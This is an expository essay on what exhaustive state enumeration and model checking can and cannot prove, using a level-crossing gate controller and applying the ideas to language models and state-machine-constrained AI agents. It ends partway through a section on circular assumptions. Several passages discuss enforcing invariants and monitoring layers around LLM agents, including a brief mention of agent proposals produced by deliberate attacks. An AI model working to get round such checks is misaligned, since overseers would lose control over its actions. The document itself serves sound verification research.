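# What a finite and fully enumerated state space does and does not guarantee about AI behavior

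## Finite-state machines, their environments and the claim to be tested

A finite-state machine is a mathematical model of a device that is always in exactly one of a fixed, finite number of conditions and moves between them in response to what happens around it. Vending machines, lifts, traffic lights and railway signals fit the model well. In 2026 several researchers also used it to restrict language-model agents to a known set of steps. Part of the appeal is that if a machine is small enough, someone can list everything it could do and check the list line by line. Whether passing this check shows that the machine will not hurt anybody is a separate question.

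### States, transitions and a gate

A system's state is everything it carries from one step to the next that can affect what it does later. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, call it a summary of the past. One of their examples is a counter at the entrance to a parking garage. How the counter should react to the next car depends only on the current count, not on which cars came in or in what order. For a garage with M spaces, the counter has M + 1 possible states, the numbers 0 to M. A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in.

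A transition is a step from one state to the next, which may be the same state again. An input triggers it, and the machine may emit an action as it goes. To define a machine completely, one gives its states, its possible inputs, its possible actions, the state it starts in, and an update function that assigns a next state and an action to every pair of state and input:

update: States × Inputs → States × Actions

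Consider a gate at a level crossing, where a road and a railway line meet at the same height. Computer scientists have long used crossings as a test problem. The version in Olderog and Dierks's *Real-Time Systems*, which they credit to Heitmeyer and Lynch, includes the gate's angle and the time it takes to move. The version here is much simpler. Its controller, the finite-state machine whose safety is in question, has two states, UP and DOWN, and starts in UP. At each step it receives one of three inputs: *approach* when a sensor up the line detects an oncoming train, *leave* when a sensor beyond the road detects a departing one, and *none* when neither sensor fires.

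| State | Input | Next state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP | approach | DOWN | lower the gate |
| UP | leave | UP | do nothing |
| UP | none | UP | do nothing |
| DOWN | approach | DOWN | do nothing |
| DOWN | leave | UP | raise the gate |
| DOWN | none | DOWN | do nothing |

The controller consists entirely of a table with six rows, one for each combination of its two states and three inputs. If "do nothing" counts as an action, the controller emits exactly one action for each input. The LessWrong forum post *realizability for finite state reactive agents* calls devices of this kind "finite state reactive agents."

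The table also specifies what happens in cases that an informal description would probably omit, such as a *leave* signal that arrives while the controller is already in UP. Lee and Seshia likewise observe that nobody describing their garage counter informally would think to mention a car that departs when the count is 0, but the finite-state model specifies that the count stays at 0. They consider it a major advantage of such models that "they define all possible behaviors", which here means all possible behaviors of the machine.

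### The environment and the closed loop

A controller's environment is everything outside it that supplies its inputs or that its actions change. The gate controller's environment includes the trains, the two sensors, the motor, the arm across the road, and the people waiting behind the arm. Olderog and Dierks use the engineering term "plant" for the physical part of the environment and draw the controller as a computer that reads the plant through sensors and changes it through actuators such as motors and valves.

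A controller and its environment form a closed loop when they run together and each affects the other. For example, the thermostat in Lee and Seshia's book has two states, heating and cooling, and a target of 20 degrees Celsius. In the heating state, the heater stays on until the room reaches 22 degrees, and in the cooling state, it stays off until the room falls to 18. The heater changes the temperature, which is the thermostat's next input. An analysis of only the two states and their transitions is open-loop, while one that also includes the room is closed-loop.

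A controller's states are not the states of its environment, though the two are easily confused. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (Patsantzis, 2025) makes this distinction in a footnote. Its controllers navigate mazes, and each is a list of four-part entries (state, observation, action, next state), like the rows of the gate's table. With 4 states, 15 observations and 4 actions, there are 4 × 15 × 4 × 4 = 960 possible entries, and none of them contains a map of the maze or the agent's position in it. A separate program has to run the loop, passing observations to the controller and carrying out its actions. Likewise, DOWN at the crossing is a value in the controller's memory and is distinct from the physical position of the arm, though the two usually agree.

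### Properties and specifications

A run is the sequence of inputs, states and actions in one history of a system, from the start. A property is a precise, checkable statement about runs. "Immediately after every *approach*, the controller is in DOWN" is a property, and the table is enough to check it. Only two rows have *approach* as their input, and both lead to DOWN, so the property holds in every run of any length.

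Road users care about a different property, that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. Olderog and Dierks write it as

for all times t: Cr(t) ⇒ Cl(t)

where Cr(t) means that a train is in the crossing at time t, and Cl(t) that the gate is fully closed at time t. They follow the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in classing this as a safety property, one which states that something bad never happens. A single moment with a train in the crossing and the gate not fully closed is enough to refute it. But neither Cr nor Cl occurs anywhere in the six rows. To check the formula, somebody has to add a description of the trains and the arm, and that description will contain environment assumptions: statements about the environment on which the proof depends. The list in Olderog and Dierks opens with the assumption that the track is empty at the start, which is reasonable and which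 no inspection of the controller could confirm.

A specification is the set of properties that a system has to satisfy. One property is rarely enough. Olderog and Dierks point out that a crossing with permanently closed gates is safe but useless to traffic, so they add a utility requirement that the gates be open whenever they don't need to be closed for safety, allowing for the time they take to move.

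Lee and Seshia describe formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be checked. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete run that violates the property. Model checking does this by automatically searching the states of the combined model. A yes means that the system as modelled has the property in the environment as modelled.

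### Finite, enumerated, understood

People who call a system "finite-state" often have something stronger in mind than finiteness, and three different claims tend to get mixed up.

A state space is finite if its number of states has an upper limit. This is a very weak condition, since any digital computer with a fixed amount of memory satisfies it. Lee and Seshia give the example of a system and environment with 100 true-or-false variables between them, which they call a small number in practice. The combination can have 2^100 states, or roughly 10^30.

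Language models are finite in this sense too. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved that any model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a limited window of preceding text is equivalent to a finite Markov chain. Such a chain is a machine that moves among a finite set of states with fixed probabilities. Each state is one possible text that fits in the window, so a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens give on the order of T^K states. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the transition table would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries. Zekri and colleagues correctly call the possible sequences enumerable in the mathematical sense, but there are far too many to list in practice.

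*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) gives the same count but argues that it overstates the difficulty, because only a few tokens can sensibly follow any given stretch of text. Excluding gibberish would remove most of the texts, but still leave far too many. Even if only ten tokens could follow each prefix, a window of 2,048 tokens would allow more than 10^2000 texts. Users can also type gibberish, so those texts can't be ignored.

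A state space is enumerated when someone has written down every state and every transition, or a program has visited them all. Knowing only how many there are is not enough. The gate controller's state space is enumerated, and so is that of a toy language model that Zekri and colleagues trained on a string of zeros and ones. With two possible tokens and a window of three tokens, the model has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and they obtained its whole 14-by-14 transition table by prompting it.

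Diagrams can make a state space look enumerated when it isn't. Lee and Seshia combine a traffic-light controller with a model of pedestrians and draw the result with four bubbles, but each bubble also contains a counter, so the combined system has 188 states. The same thing happens on a larger scale in *HEXIS* (2026), a method for compiling the skills of AI agents into state machines. Its machines have a finite set of named states and a set of typed variables. In some named states, a language model writes its output into the variables, and later steps read them. The variables are therefore part of the state by the definition above, and a list of the named states leaves out most of what the machine carries forward.

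Somebody understands a state if they can explain what being in it means and what will follow from it. A complete list of states can exist without anyone understanding them. An exercise in Lee and Seshia's book presents a machine with six states, a to f, a single input and a complete table of six rows. Even so, it takes a minute to notice that the machine only emits a 1 on the first input and on every third input after that, and that three states would have been enough. If the table had six million rows, perhaps nobody would notice. A machine can also be easy to understand but tedious to list, like the counter for a garage with 10,000 spaces.

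The gate controller is in DOWN if and only if the last input other than *none* was *approach*, so DOWN describes only the signals the controller has received. The friendly names in the gate's table can mislead in this way, since a reader may take DOWN to mean that a train is near.

### The argument

The inference from an enumerated controller to a safe one can now take an explicit form:

1. The check has covered every listed state and found no violation of the property.
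2. The check covers every environment the system will meet.
3. The list describes the system that runs.
4. The checked property rules out the harm in question.

Therefore the system does no such harm.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. By premise 3, any run of the real system is also a run of the listed system, and by premise 2 it takes place in an environment that the check covered. The run therefore has the checked property by premise 1, and by premise 4 a run with this property contains no harm of the kind in question. Any disagreement has to be about whether the premises are true of a particular system. The conclusion covers only one named kind of harm, so it does not establish that the system is safe in general.

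Enumeration bears only on premise 1. The other three premises concern the inputs to verification that Lee and Seshia list. Premise 2 is about the model of the environment, premise 3 is about the model of the system, and premise 4 is about the property to be checked. People settle all three inputs before the search starts, and the search does not test them. Rechecking the six rows of the gate's table therefore yields no information about how trains behave on the line, what software is running in the box beside the track, or whether a lowered arm is enough to keep people off the rails.

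Even premise 1 requires someone to do the checking as well as list the states. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes an AI consultation agent with nine states, including DIAGNOSE, PRESCRIBE and REVIEW, and precisely states properties it should have, such as that every prescription eventually leads to a review or an abort. These properties are "in principle model-checkable", but the paper leaves mechanized checking for later and relies on enforcement while the agent runs and checks on its logs. These measures are useful, but they provide weaker evidence than an exhaustive search, and a log can show that a prescription never led to a review or an abort only once the consultation is over.

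People who build such systems are familiar with the gap that premise 3 has to close. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (2026) describes a policy-enforcement system with the states Monitor, Alert and Enforce. It adopts the formal-methods distinction between an explicit specification of behavior and evidence that an implementation satisfies it.

The four-premise argument is a reconstruction. No published statement of the whole inference has been found, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Some wording in the field does encourage the inference, however. Gurfinkel's (2019) lecture slides, *Automated Program Verification with Software Model Checking*, describe static analysis (reasoning about a program without running it) as exhaustive, covering "all possible executions under all possible environments and inputs". This most naturally means that the analysis covers everything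 that could arrive at the program's inputs, but a newcomer could easily take it to mean that premise 2 holds automatically. In the same slides, the analysis receives its specification from outside, so they don't guarantee premise 4 either.

The closest published work is Sterling's *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), in which language-model agents can only propose changes to a shared state. A central component, the meta-agent, commits a change only if it preserves every declared invariant, a property that must hold in every state. Suppose the invariant is a spending limit of $100,000, and one agent wants to spend $45,000 while another wants to spend $60,000. Either proposal is within the limit, but together they exceed it by $5,000, so the meta-agent refuses whichever comes second. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose,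 even if a proposal results from a hallucination or a deliberate attack, and calls this a "semantic guarantee of safety". The proof serves the same purpose as premise 1, but uses the rules of a typed programming calculus instead of listing states.

Sterling also states limits to the guarantee. If someone specifies an invariant badly, the system will enforce it and still misbehave in the real world. The paper puts this out of scope, which leaves premise 4 to the user. It also excludes the faithful recording of outside signals, which is part of premise 2. On premise 3, Sterling notes that real-world software is buggy and recommends wrapping each agent in another layer that watches for the behavior the proof rules out.

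## What an exhaustive search proves, and how large a space it can cover

Reading two rows of the gate's table was enough to show that the controller is in DOWN after every *approach*. Road users also care where the train is, so checking the property they care about requires searching combinations of controller state and train position. Premise 1 holds only if this search misses nothing. The search takes three rounds for the gate, but a plain search would never finish for many systems people would like to check, including language models.

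### Searching the gate

Suppose a single train uses the line and is always Far from the crossing, Near it, or On it. At each step the train either stays where it is or moves to the next position in the order Far, Near, On, returning to Far after On. The controller receives *approach* when the train moves from Far to Near, *leave* when it moves from On to Far, and *none* otherwise. It reacts within the same step. At the start, the controller is in UP and the train is Far.

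Two controller states and three positions give six combinations, but not all of them can occur. A combination is reachable if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from the start. Greaves, in *ABD*, a page of Cambridge lecture notes, gives the algorithm for finding the reachable states in one line: add successors until closure. In full, it goes like this:

1. Start a list with the initial states.
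2. Take a state from the list that the search has not yet expanded, and work out every state that could follow it, for every input the environment could supply.
3. Add to the list any of these that are not already on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to expand.
5. Test each state on the list. If one breaks the property, trace the steps back to the start, which gives a counterexample.

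| Round | State expanded | If the train stays | If the train moves on | New on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UP, Far | UP, Far | DOWN, Near | DOWN, Near |
| 2 | DOWN, Near | DOWN, Near | DOWN, On | DOWN, On |
| 3 | DOWN, On | DOWN, On | UP, Far | nothing |

Three of the six combinations are reachable, and none of them has the controller in UP with the train On. The algorithm halts on any finite state space because it expands each state only once.

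### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

"The controller is never in UP while the train is On" is a safety property, so a single finite run can refute it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that whenever the controller is in DOWN, it later returns to UP. No finite run can refute a liveness property, because however long the drivers have waited, the gate might still rise at the next step.

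A counterexample to a liveness property therefore has to be an infinite run. In a finite state space, an infinite run must return to a state it has already visited, so a search can look for a path from the start into a loop in which the good thing never happens. The gate model has such a loop, because the train can move to Near and stay there forever, perhaps because it has broken down, while the controller stays in DOWN. Proving the liveness property requires a fairness assumption, in this case that the train never stays in one position forever. Every remaining loop then passes through UP. Like any other assumption about the environment, this one may not hold for a real train.

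Temporal logics are formal languages for writing such properties down. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, describe the two that checkers use most. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, and a model satisfies an LTL formula if all of its runs do. With G for "at every step", the gate's safety property is

G ¬(UP ∧ On)

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes branching futures. Each of its operators carries an A, for "on every future", or an E, for "on at least one future". With F for "at some step", the formula

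AG EF UP

means that from every reachable state there is at least one way to get back to UP. The gate model satisfies it even without the fairness assumption, since a train that has stopped could always move on. LTL can't express this property, because it has no way to talk about a future that is possible but might not happen.

Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the state graph times the length of the formula. For LTL, the time is still proportional to the size of the graph but grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so this may be tolerable, and in practice the obstacle is the size of the graph.

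### What a positive result establishes

When the search stops, the list contains every initial state, no allowed step leads from a state on the list to one that isn't on it, and no state on the list breaks the property. By induction on the number of steps, every run stays on the list. The list has only three entries, but the argument covers runs of any length, however unlikely any particular step is. Testing can't give this guarantee, because even after a million test trains pass safely, the next one might not.

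The result covers only the model that was searched. For the gate, that model includes the six-row table, one train that never reverses, sensors that never fail, a controller that reacts at once, and a start in UP with the train Far. The last condition is easy to overlook. If a technician restarts the controller while a train is Near, the controller begins in UP and stays there as the train moves from Near to On, because no sensor fires. The table is the same, but the search didn't start with the controller in UP and the train Near. Olderog and Dierks exclude this case by assuming that the track is empty at the start.

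A search that finds a violation is in some ways more useful than one that finds none, because it produces a counterexample, a run that anyone can replay. Clarke and colleagues note that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples.

### State explosion and its remedies

A system with n yes-or-no variables has up to 2^n states. Three hundred such variables fit into 38 bytes of memory but have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80. Similarly, n components with m states each can have m^n joint states. One crossing with its train has three reachable states, so fifty independent crossings have 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23. This rapid growth is called the state explosion problem, and complexity theory shows that it is unavoidable in the worst case. At the time of the Turing lecture, listing states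 one by one was adequate for systems with about a million states.

Symbolic model checking describes a set of states with a formula instead of listing them, and the formula can be short even when the set is very large. With 300 true-or-false variables, the formula "variable 1 is true" describes 2^299 states. In 1987 McMillan realized that binary decision diagrams could store such formulas. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart that tests the variables in a fixed order and stores repeated parts only once. The search is the same as above, except that each round adds the successors of a whole set in one operation. According to Clarke and colleagues, this soon made it possible to verify examples with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements reached 10^120.

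The saving depends on regularity in the state space, and some systems don't have enough of it. The standard example is a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, where the diagram for the middle output bit grows exponentially with n, whatever order the variables are tested in. A modest multiplier may therefore be infeasible to check while a system with 10^120 states may be easy, so the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty.

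Bounded model checking gives up some coverage to get around this. It asks whether the property can fail within k steps, and writes the question as a single formula:

I(v₀) ∧ R(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ (¬P(v₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(vₖ))

Here I picks out the initial states, R the allowed steps, and P the states that satisfy the property. A program called a SAT solver then looks for values that make the formula true, and any such values describe a counterexample. In one circuit with 9,510 memory elements and 9,499 inputs, this method found a bug 37 steps deep in 69 seconds. If there is no solution, the property might still fail at step k + 1, so the result is a full proof only if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. For the gate, k = 2 is enough, but for a large circuit the required k is hard to work out.

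Abstraction shrinks the model by merging states. For example, the counter for a parking garage with 10,000 spaces has 10,001 states, which can be merged into EMPTY, SOME and FULL. Every step of the real counter has a counterpart in the three-state version, so if all runs of the three-state version have a property, all runs of the real counter have it too. But the three-state version can violate a property that the real counter satisfies, such as the property that at least three cars must enter an empty garage before it is full. In the three-state version, one car can take the garage from EMPTY to SOME and a second from SOME to FULL. This counterexample is spurious because no run of the real counter matches it.

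In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Microsoft's SLAM project used on software, the checker automatically tests each counterexample on the original system. A real counterexample reveals a bug, and the checker uses a spurious one to decide which merged state to split. In the garage example, splitting the count of 1 off from SOME is enough. Filling an empty garage then takes at least three steps in the four-state abstraction, which proves that it also takes at least three in the real system of 10,001 states.

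How much this saves depends on the property. To prove that at least *10,000* cars must enter, the shortest abstract path from empty to full has to be 10,000 steps long, so the refined model needs all 10,001 states again. Proofs also carry over from the abstract model to the real one only for properties of all runs. The abstract counter can fill up in two steps and the real one can't, so proving that something is possible in the abstract model doesn't prove that it is possible in the garage.

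### Language models as finite Markov chains

Zekri and colleagues show that a language model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain whose states are the nonempty texts that fit in its window. At each step, the model picks a token and appends it to the current text, dropping the oldest token if the window was already full. The next text depends only on the current text and the token picked, so the process is a Markov chain. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, it has T + T² + … + T^K states.

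For the toy model of zeros and ones, with T = 2, K = 3 and therefore 14 states, some rows of the transition table are:

| Current text | Possible next texts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00, 01 |
| 01 | 010, 011 |
| 011 | 110, 111 |
| 111 | 110, 111 |

Each text has exactly two possible successors, one per token, so 28 of the 14 × 14 = 196 entries in the transition table are nonzero. The six shorter texts cannot recur once the window is full.

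For a large model, the number of nonzero entries is about T^(K+1), or about 10^9632 for GPT-3. GPT-3's training data contained about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Even if each token had shown the model a different transition, training would have covered about one transition in 10^9620.

A faster computer wouldn't solve another problem with exhaustive search, which is that every text is reachable if a language model samples directly from its token probabilities. The softmax function that computes those probabilities never outputs exactly zero, so any full window can lead to any other within K steps. A plain reachability search would therefore find that a property such as "the model never writes this sentence" is false for every sentence that fits in the window. Decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens remove some of these transitions. Without such a rule, it is more useful to measure how probable a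 bad text is than to check whether it is reachable.

That can be hard to compute as well. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding the exact probability that a model's text ends at a given length is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. The proof constructs a model that writes a random true or false value for each of a formula's variables, then stops at once if those values satisfy the formula. The probability of stopping at that length gives the number of solutions. This is a worst-case result. No efficient method works for all models unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is wrong, but a particular trained model may be easier.

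Finiteness alone therefore provides almost no evidence of safety. It shows only that a complete check is possible in principle. Two language models with the same vocabulary and context window have the same states, even if one is harmless and the other helps with poisonings. They differ only in their transition probabilities.

Researchers who apply model checking to text generation first shrink the chain. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start from a single prompt and keep only the most likely tokens at each step, until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a cap. For Google's Gemma model, three tokens were enough on average to reach 90%. But the omissions accumulate over many steps. If every step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, ten steps keep about 35%, and the check does not cover the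 other 65%.

A year later, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, used the probability of the omitted branches to bound the error. If the kept branches that satisfy a property have total probability p, and the branches cut off have total probability q, the true probability of the property lies between p and p + q. They tested this on a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps for machine parts, with 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible part descriptions. A version trained on 15% of the descriptions got every test part right, but an average of 9.3% of its probability lay on branches the search had cut off. For the version trained on 70%, the cut-off share was 2.6%.

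The bounds are less helpful for ruling out bad outputs. In the versions trained on at least 10% of the data, no branch that the search kept had its manufacturing steps in the wrong order, but Spieker and colleagues point out that the branches it dropped could still contain one that did. The computation required also grows quickly. For a molecule-writing model with 87 million parameters, a chain at most 20 tokens deep had 13,150 states on average and took about eight minutes to build for each prompt.

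### Every input of a very small transformer

If a model is small enough, it can be tested on every possible input, without leaving any out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied single-layer versions of the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Each model was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They ran 151 separately trained models on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The average accuracy was 99.92%, which means that a model got about 13,000 inputs wrong on average. Because every input was tested, each model's accuracy is proven rather than estimated from a sample.

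The brute-force check took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per model. It was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers, since each additional number means 64 times as many inputs to check. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how the models work. They found that the models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. They also proved that if a model of this design is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the more varied sequences built from them. Checking only the simple sequences cut the work by a factor of about four million, to 2^25 operations, but the accuracy they could guarantee fell to 95%. Proofs that left out still more took about 2^21 operations, and the best of these guaranteed 70%.

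The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about any part of the model it doesn't examine. Small errors in several parts might cancel out in practice, but without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof has to assume they add up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. The guarantees also cover only average accuracy, with every input counted equally. A model guaranteed to be at least 95% accurate could still fail on all the inputs that matter most, and only the brute-force check identifies which inputs fail.

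Later work has used compact proofs largely to grade explanations of networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports proofs for a large fraction of its networks, and many of the networks for which the method failed turned out not to fit the proposed explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the tightness of such a proof to measure how accurate an explanation is, and its brevity to measure how simple the explanation is. A complete table of inputs and outputs scores badly on simplicity. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes a similar objection to earlier work that enumerated all the inputs to part of a network, arguing that a description as long as the thing it describes doesn't explain it.

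Checking every input can find errors that sampled tests miss. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers designed to be converted into readable Python code, and warns that even a perfect score on a sampled test set doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. On a task that involves counting how often each item occurs, training on more examples with large counts produced programs that answered every input in the checked domain correctly. These exhaustive checks were practical only for small domains.

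Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, combined enumeration with a solver. The smaller of two experiments used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, choosing the closing quotation mark or the closing bracket that matches an opening one. Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so running the model on all of them shows whether its answers are right. Enumeration can't show whether each answer stays the same under every small change to the numbers in the network's final layer, because there are infinitely many such changes. The solver showed that each answer does stay the same for changes of up to 0.01.

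The larger experiment used a model the size of GPT-2 and covered 1,280 prompts. Somani made the model checkable by removing its normalization layers and replacing some of its attention components with short programs, then checked a small circuit that closes quotation marks. The proof applies to this rebuilt circuit on those prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside that set.

### Networks designed to have short lists

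Another approach is to build a network so that checking a short list of states covers a very large number of inputs. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language specifications, without training, and proved 12 of them exact on every input in a stated domain. None of the networks is a transformer. One checks the Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors in card numbers, for all 10^16 strings of 16 digits. Each digit adds between 0 and 9 to a running total, so the total lies between 0 and 144, and a digit-by-digit search needs only 145 states.

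Outside their domains, some of these networks give wrong answers without warning. One finds the shortest path through a road map and is exact up to a distance of 4,096, but it returns 4,096 for every greater distance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted that, on a path whose links all have length 5, the first error would come at link 820.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) extended this to inputs of unlimited length. The model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small vision-language model further trained in pencil-and-paper arithmetic. At each step it sees three cells of a worksheet and an instruction such as "add", and outputs a digit, a carry and what to do next. Ordinary software then writes the result and moves to the next cells. Only 2,446 different views can come up, however long the numbers are, and a laptop checked them all in three and a half minutes. Mohsenvand proved, by the same induction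 that covers all runs of the gate, that if the model is right on every view, it is right on every calculation. The proof assumes that the surrounding software presents the right cells and follows the right procedure.

This works only because each step depends on its view alone. Mohsenvand also proved that if a step can read the earlier steps, as a language model does when it reasons in writing, no finite set of tests is enough. For any such set, there is a model that passes every test and then fails on a longer run. The theorem applies when the text can grow without limit. A model with a maximum window does have a complete finite test, but the test consists of every text that fits in the window, so its size is again T^K.

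Training can sometimes produce a short list too. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained attention layers to chain family relations, for example to decide whether one person is another's ancestor. The layers were designed so that each one amounts to a finite table after training. Finite checks proved 23 of them correct for any number of statements. The proofs assume that the family relations contain no cycles and that the language model supplying the statements has read them correctly, so a misread sentence can still produce a wrong answer.

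Formal guarantees for ordinary language models are still far more local. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and a related method for finding circuits with provable guarantees both work only on small models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about a transformer's attention for a bounded neighborhood around a single input. Researchers also use simplified networks to interpret language models, and Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far these networks can depart from the original model when words are replaced with synonyms. They do this one layer at a time because their verifiers can't yet handle a whole model. Both guarantees cover only inputs near those the researchers chose, and a user's next prompt may not be one of them.

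## Why internal states do not settle external effects

The gate controller passed an exhaustive search in a model with one train, but Premise 2 requires a check that covers every environment the controller will meet. Even a complete list of the controller's own states can't establish that coverage, because whether anyone gets hurt depends on the controller and its environment together.

### Identical inputs, different outcomes

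Suppose a train passes a crossing where everything works. The controller receives *approach*, *none* and *leave*, goes from UP to DOWN and back, and signals the motor to lower the arm and later to raise it. Now suppose the same train passes when the motor has no power and the arm is stuck in the raised position. The controller receives the same inputs, goes through the same states and sends the same signals, but the road stays open to traffic while the train crosses it.

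The same thing can happen with any controller and any two environments that send it identical inputs. The controller starts in the same state in both, and its update function assigns exactly one next state and one action to each pair of state and input. By induction, its record of inputs, states and actions is the same in both environments. Any rule that uses this record to classify an environment as "harm" or "no harm" must therefore classify both the same way, so if harm occurs in only one, the rule misclassifies one of them. The argument also applies to a controller that makes random choices, because each possible record has the same probability in both environments.

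A sensor on the arm would let the controller distinguish the two days, but not a working arm from a stuck one whose sensor has also failed and always reports "lowered". Adding sensors reduces the number of environments the controller cannot distinguish, but some always remain.

The list could also include the states of the arm and the trains, as the search of the combined model did for one train, but these new entries would come from someone's model of the railway. An engineer who has inspected the motor and knows the timetable may have excellent reasons to trust that model, but listing its states gives no further reason to trust it.

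### A second train

Even without a stuck arm or any other broken part, the gate can fail if the line has a second track and a second train. Trains A and B each move from Far to Near to On and back to Far, as before, and the same sensors cover both tracks. The table is unchanged and has no row for two signals at once, so only one train moves at each step.

| Step | What happens | Input | Controller afterwards |
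|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A approaches | approach | DOWN, gate lowered |
| 2 | A enters the crossing | none | DOWN |
| 3 | B approaches | approach | DOWN |
| 4 | A leaves | leave | UP, gate raised |
| 5 | B enters the crossing | none | UP |

At step 5, train B is on the crossing and the gate is open. The property proved from only two rows still holds, because the controller was in DOWN immediately after both *approach* signals.

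A model checker would find this failure at once if its model included the second train. Two controller states and three positions for each train give 18 combinations, of which 13 are reachable. Two of the 13 have the controller in UP with a train On, and the shortest counterexample takes five steps. With one train, *approach* can arrive only when the controller is in UP, so the original search never used the row for *approach* in DOWN. Train B triggers that row at step 3. The controller does nothing in response, which looks sensible because the gate is already down, but it therefore keeps no record that a second train has arrived.

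A better table solves only part of the problem. Suppose there is only one train, and a faulty sensor fires a second time while the train is on the crossing. The controller again receives *approach*, *none*, *approach*, *leave*, *none*, but at step 5 the line is clear and the gate should be up. Any controller with only these inputs must respond the same way in both cases. One that counts trains would keep the gate down at step 5, which protects drivers from train B if the counter can hold the number of trains. With the faulty sensor, it would keep the road closed until somebody reset it.

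### Checking against every environment

*Module Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1996) distinguishes a closed system, whose behavior depends only on its own state, from an open system, whose behavior also depends on its environment. It compares two drink machines with the same diagram of possible steps. One boils water and then chooses between coffee and tea itself, while the other lets the customer choose. The property that tea always remains possible, written AG EF tea in the notation introduced earlier, is true of the first machine but not of the second, because every customer might choose coffee. The model checkers of the time treated both machines as closed and found that the property held for both.

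Module checking addresses this by requiring the property to hold in every environment. An environment may rule out any of its own choices as long as at least one remains. The one-train model of the gate satisfied AG EF UP because a stopped train could always move on. It fails under module checking because, in an environment where the train stops at Near permanently, the controller can never return to UP.

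Ordinary model checking already gives the right answer for properties of all runs, including safety properties and everything expressible in LTL. Checking one maximal environment, which permits every choice at every step, is enough because any other environment permits only some of the same runs and so can't introduce a new violation. Model checking and module checking can give different answers for properties that require something to remain possible. Module checking can also take far longer for these properties. It takes exponential time in the worst case for CTL in general, though formulas of the form AG EF still take only linear time.

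"Every environment" has a narrower meaning here than in premise 2, because it covers only the choices in the model. A one-train model has no second train, so module checking would not have found the failure above. The analyst could drop the model of the trains and allow any signal at any time. The property about *approach* and DOWN would still hold, but the property about trains and the road would fail, since a train could then enter without triggering a sensor.

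Redesigning the controller wouldn't help, because it can't respond to a train it never detects. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) makes the general point that no component behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. Its example is a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each wire and receives a voltage halfway between. Someone therefore has to decide which environments to exclude before a proof about external effects can be useful.

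### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes the exclusion explicit. Let C be the controller, E its environment, A an assumption about the environment and G the property that C is supposed to guarantee. In its simplest form, the rule is:

(1) E satisfies A.
(2) In every environment that satisfies A, C satisfies G.
Therefore C and E together satisfy G.

For the gate, G is the guarantee that the controller is never in UP while a train is On. A can be the assumption that there is never more than one train between the *approach* and *leave* sensors, together with the earlier assumptions that the sensors work and trains never reverse. The exhaustive search establishes line (2). Line (1) is a claim about the railway, and perhaps a signalling system that admits one train at a time makes it true. In the two-train run, the assumption fails at step 3 and the guarantee fails at step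 5. Line (2) remains true throughout, but it no longer applies to what is happening on the railway.

Separating the assumption about the environment from the guarantee about the component is useful because different people can check each one. It also lets a designer prove something about a component before knowing exactly where it will be used. *Module Checking Revisited* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1997) extends module checking to cover such assumptions, using the example of a sandwich machine known to be in a vegetarian village. But someone still has to find the right assumption, and *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) notes that in some settings a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment may be difficult or even impossible to provide.

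### Circular assumptions

In a large system, the components are often each other's environments, so the proof for each one assumes what the others guarantee. Abadi and Lamport use two tiny programs to show when this works. The variables c and d both start at 0, and one program repeatedly copies d into c while the other copies c into d.

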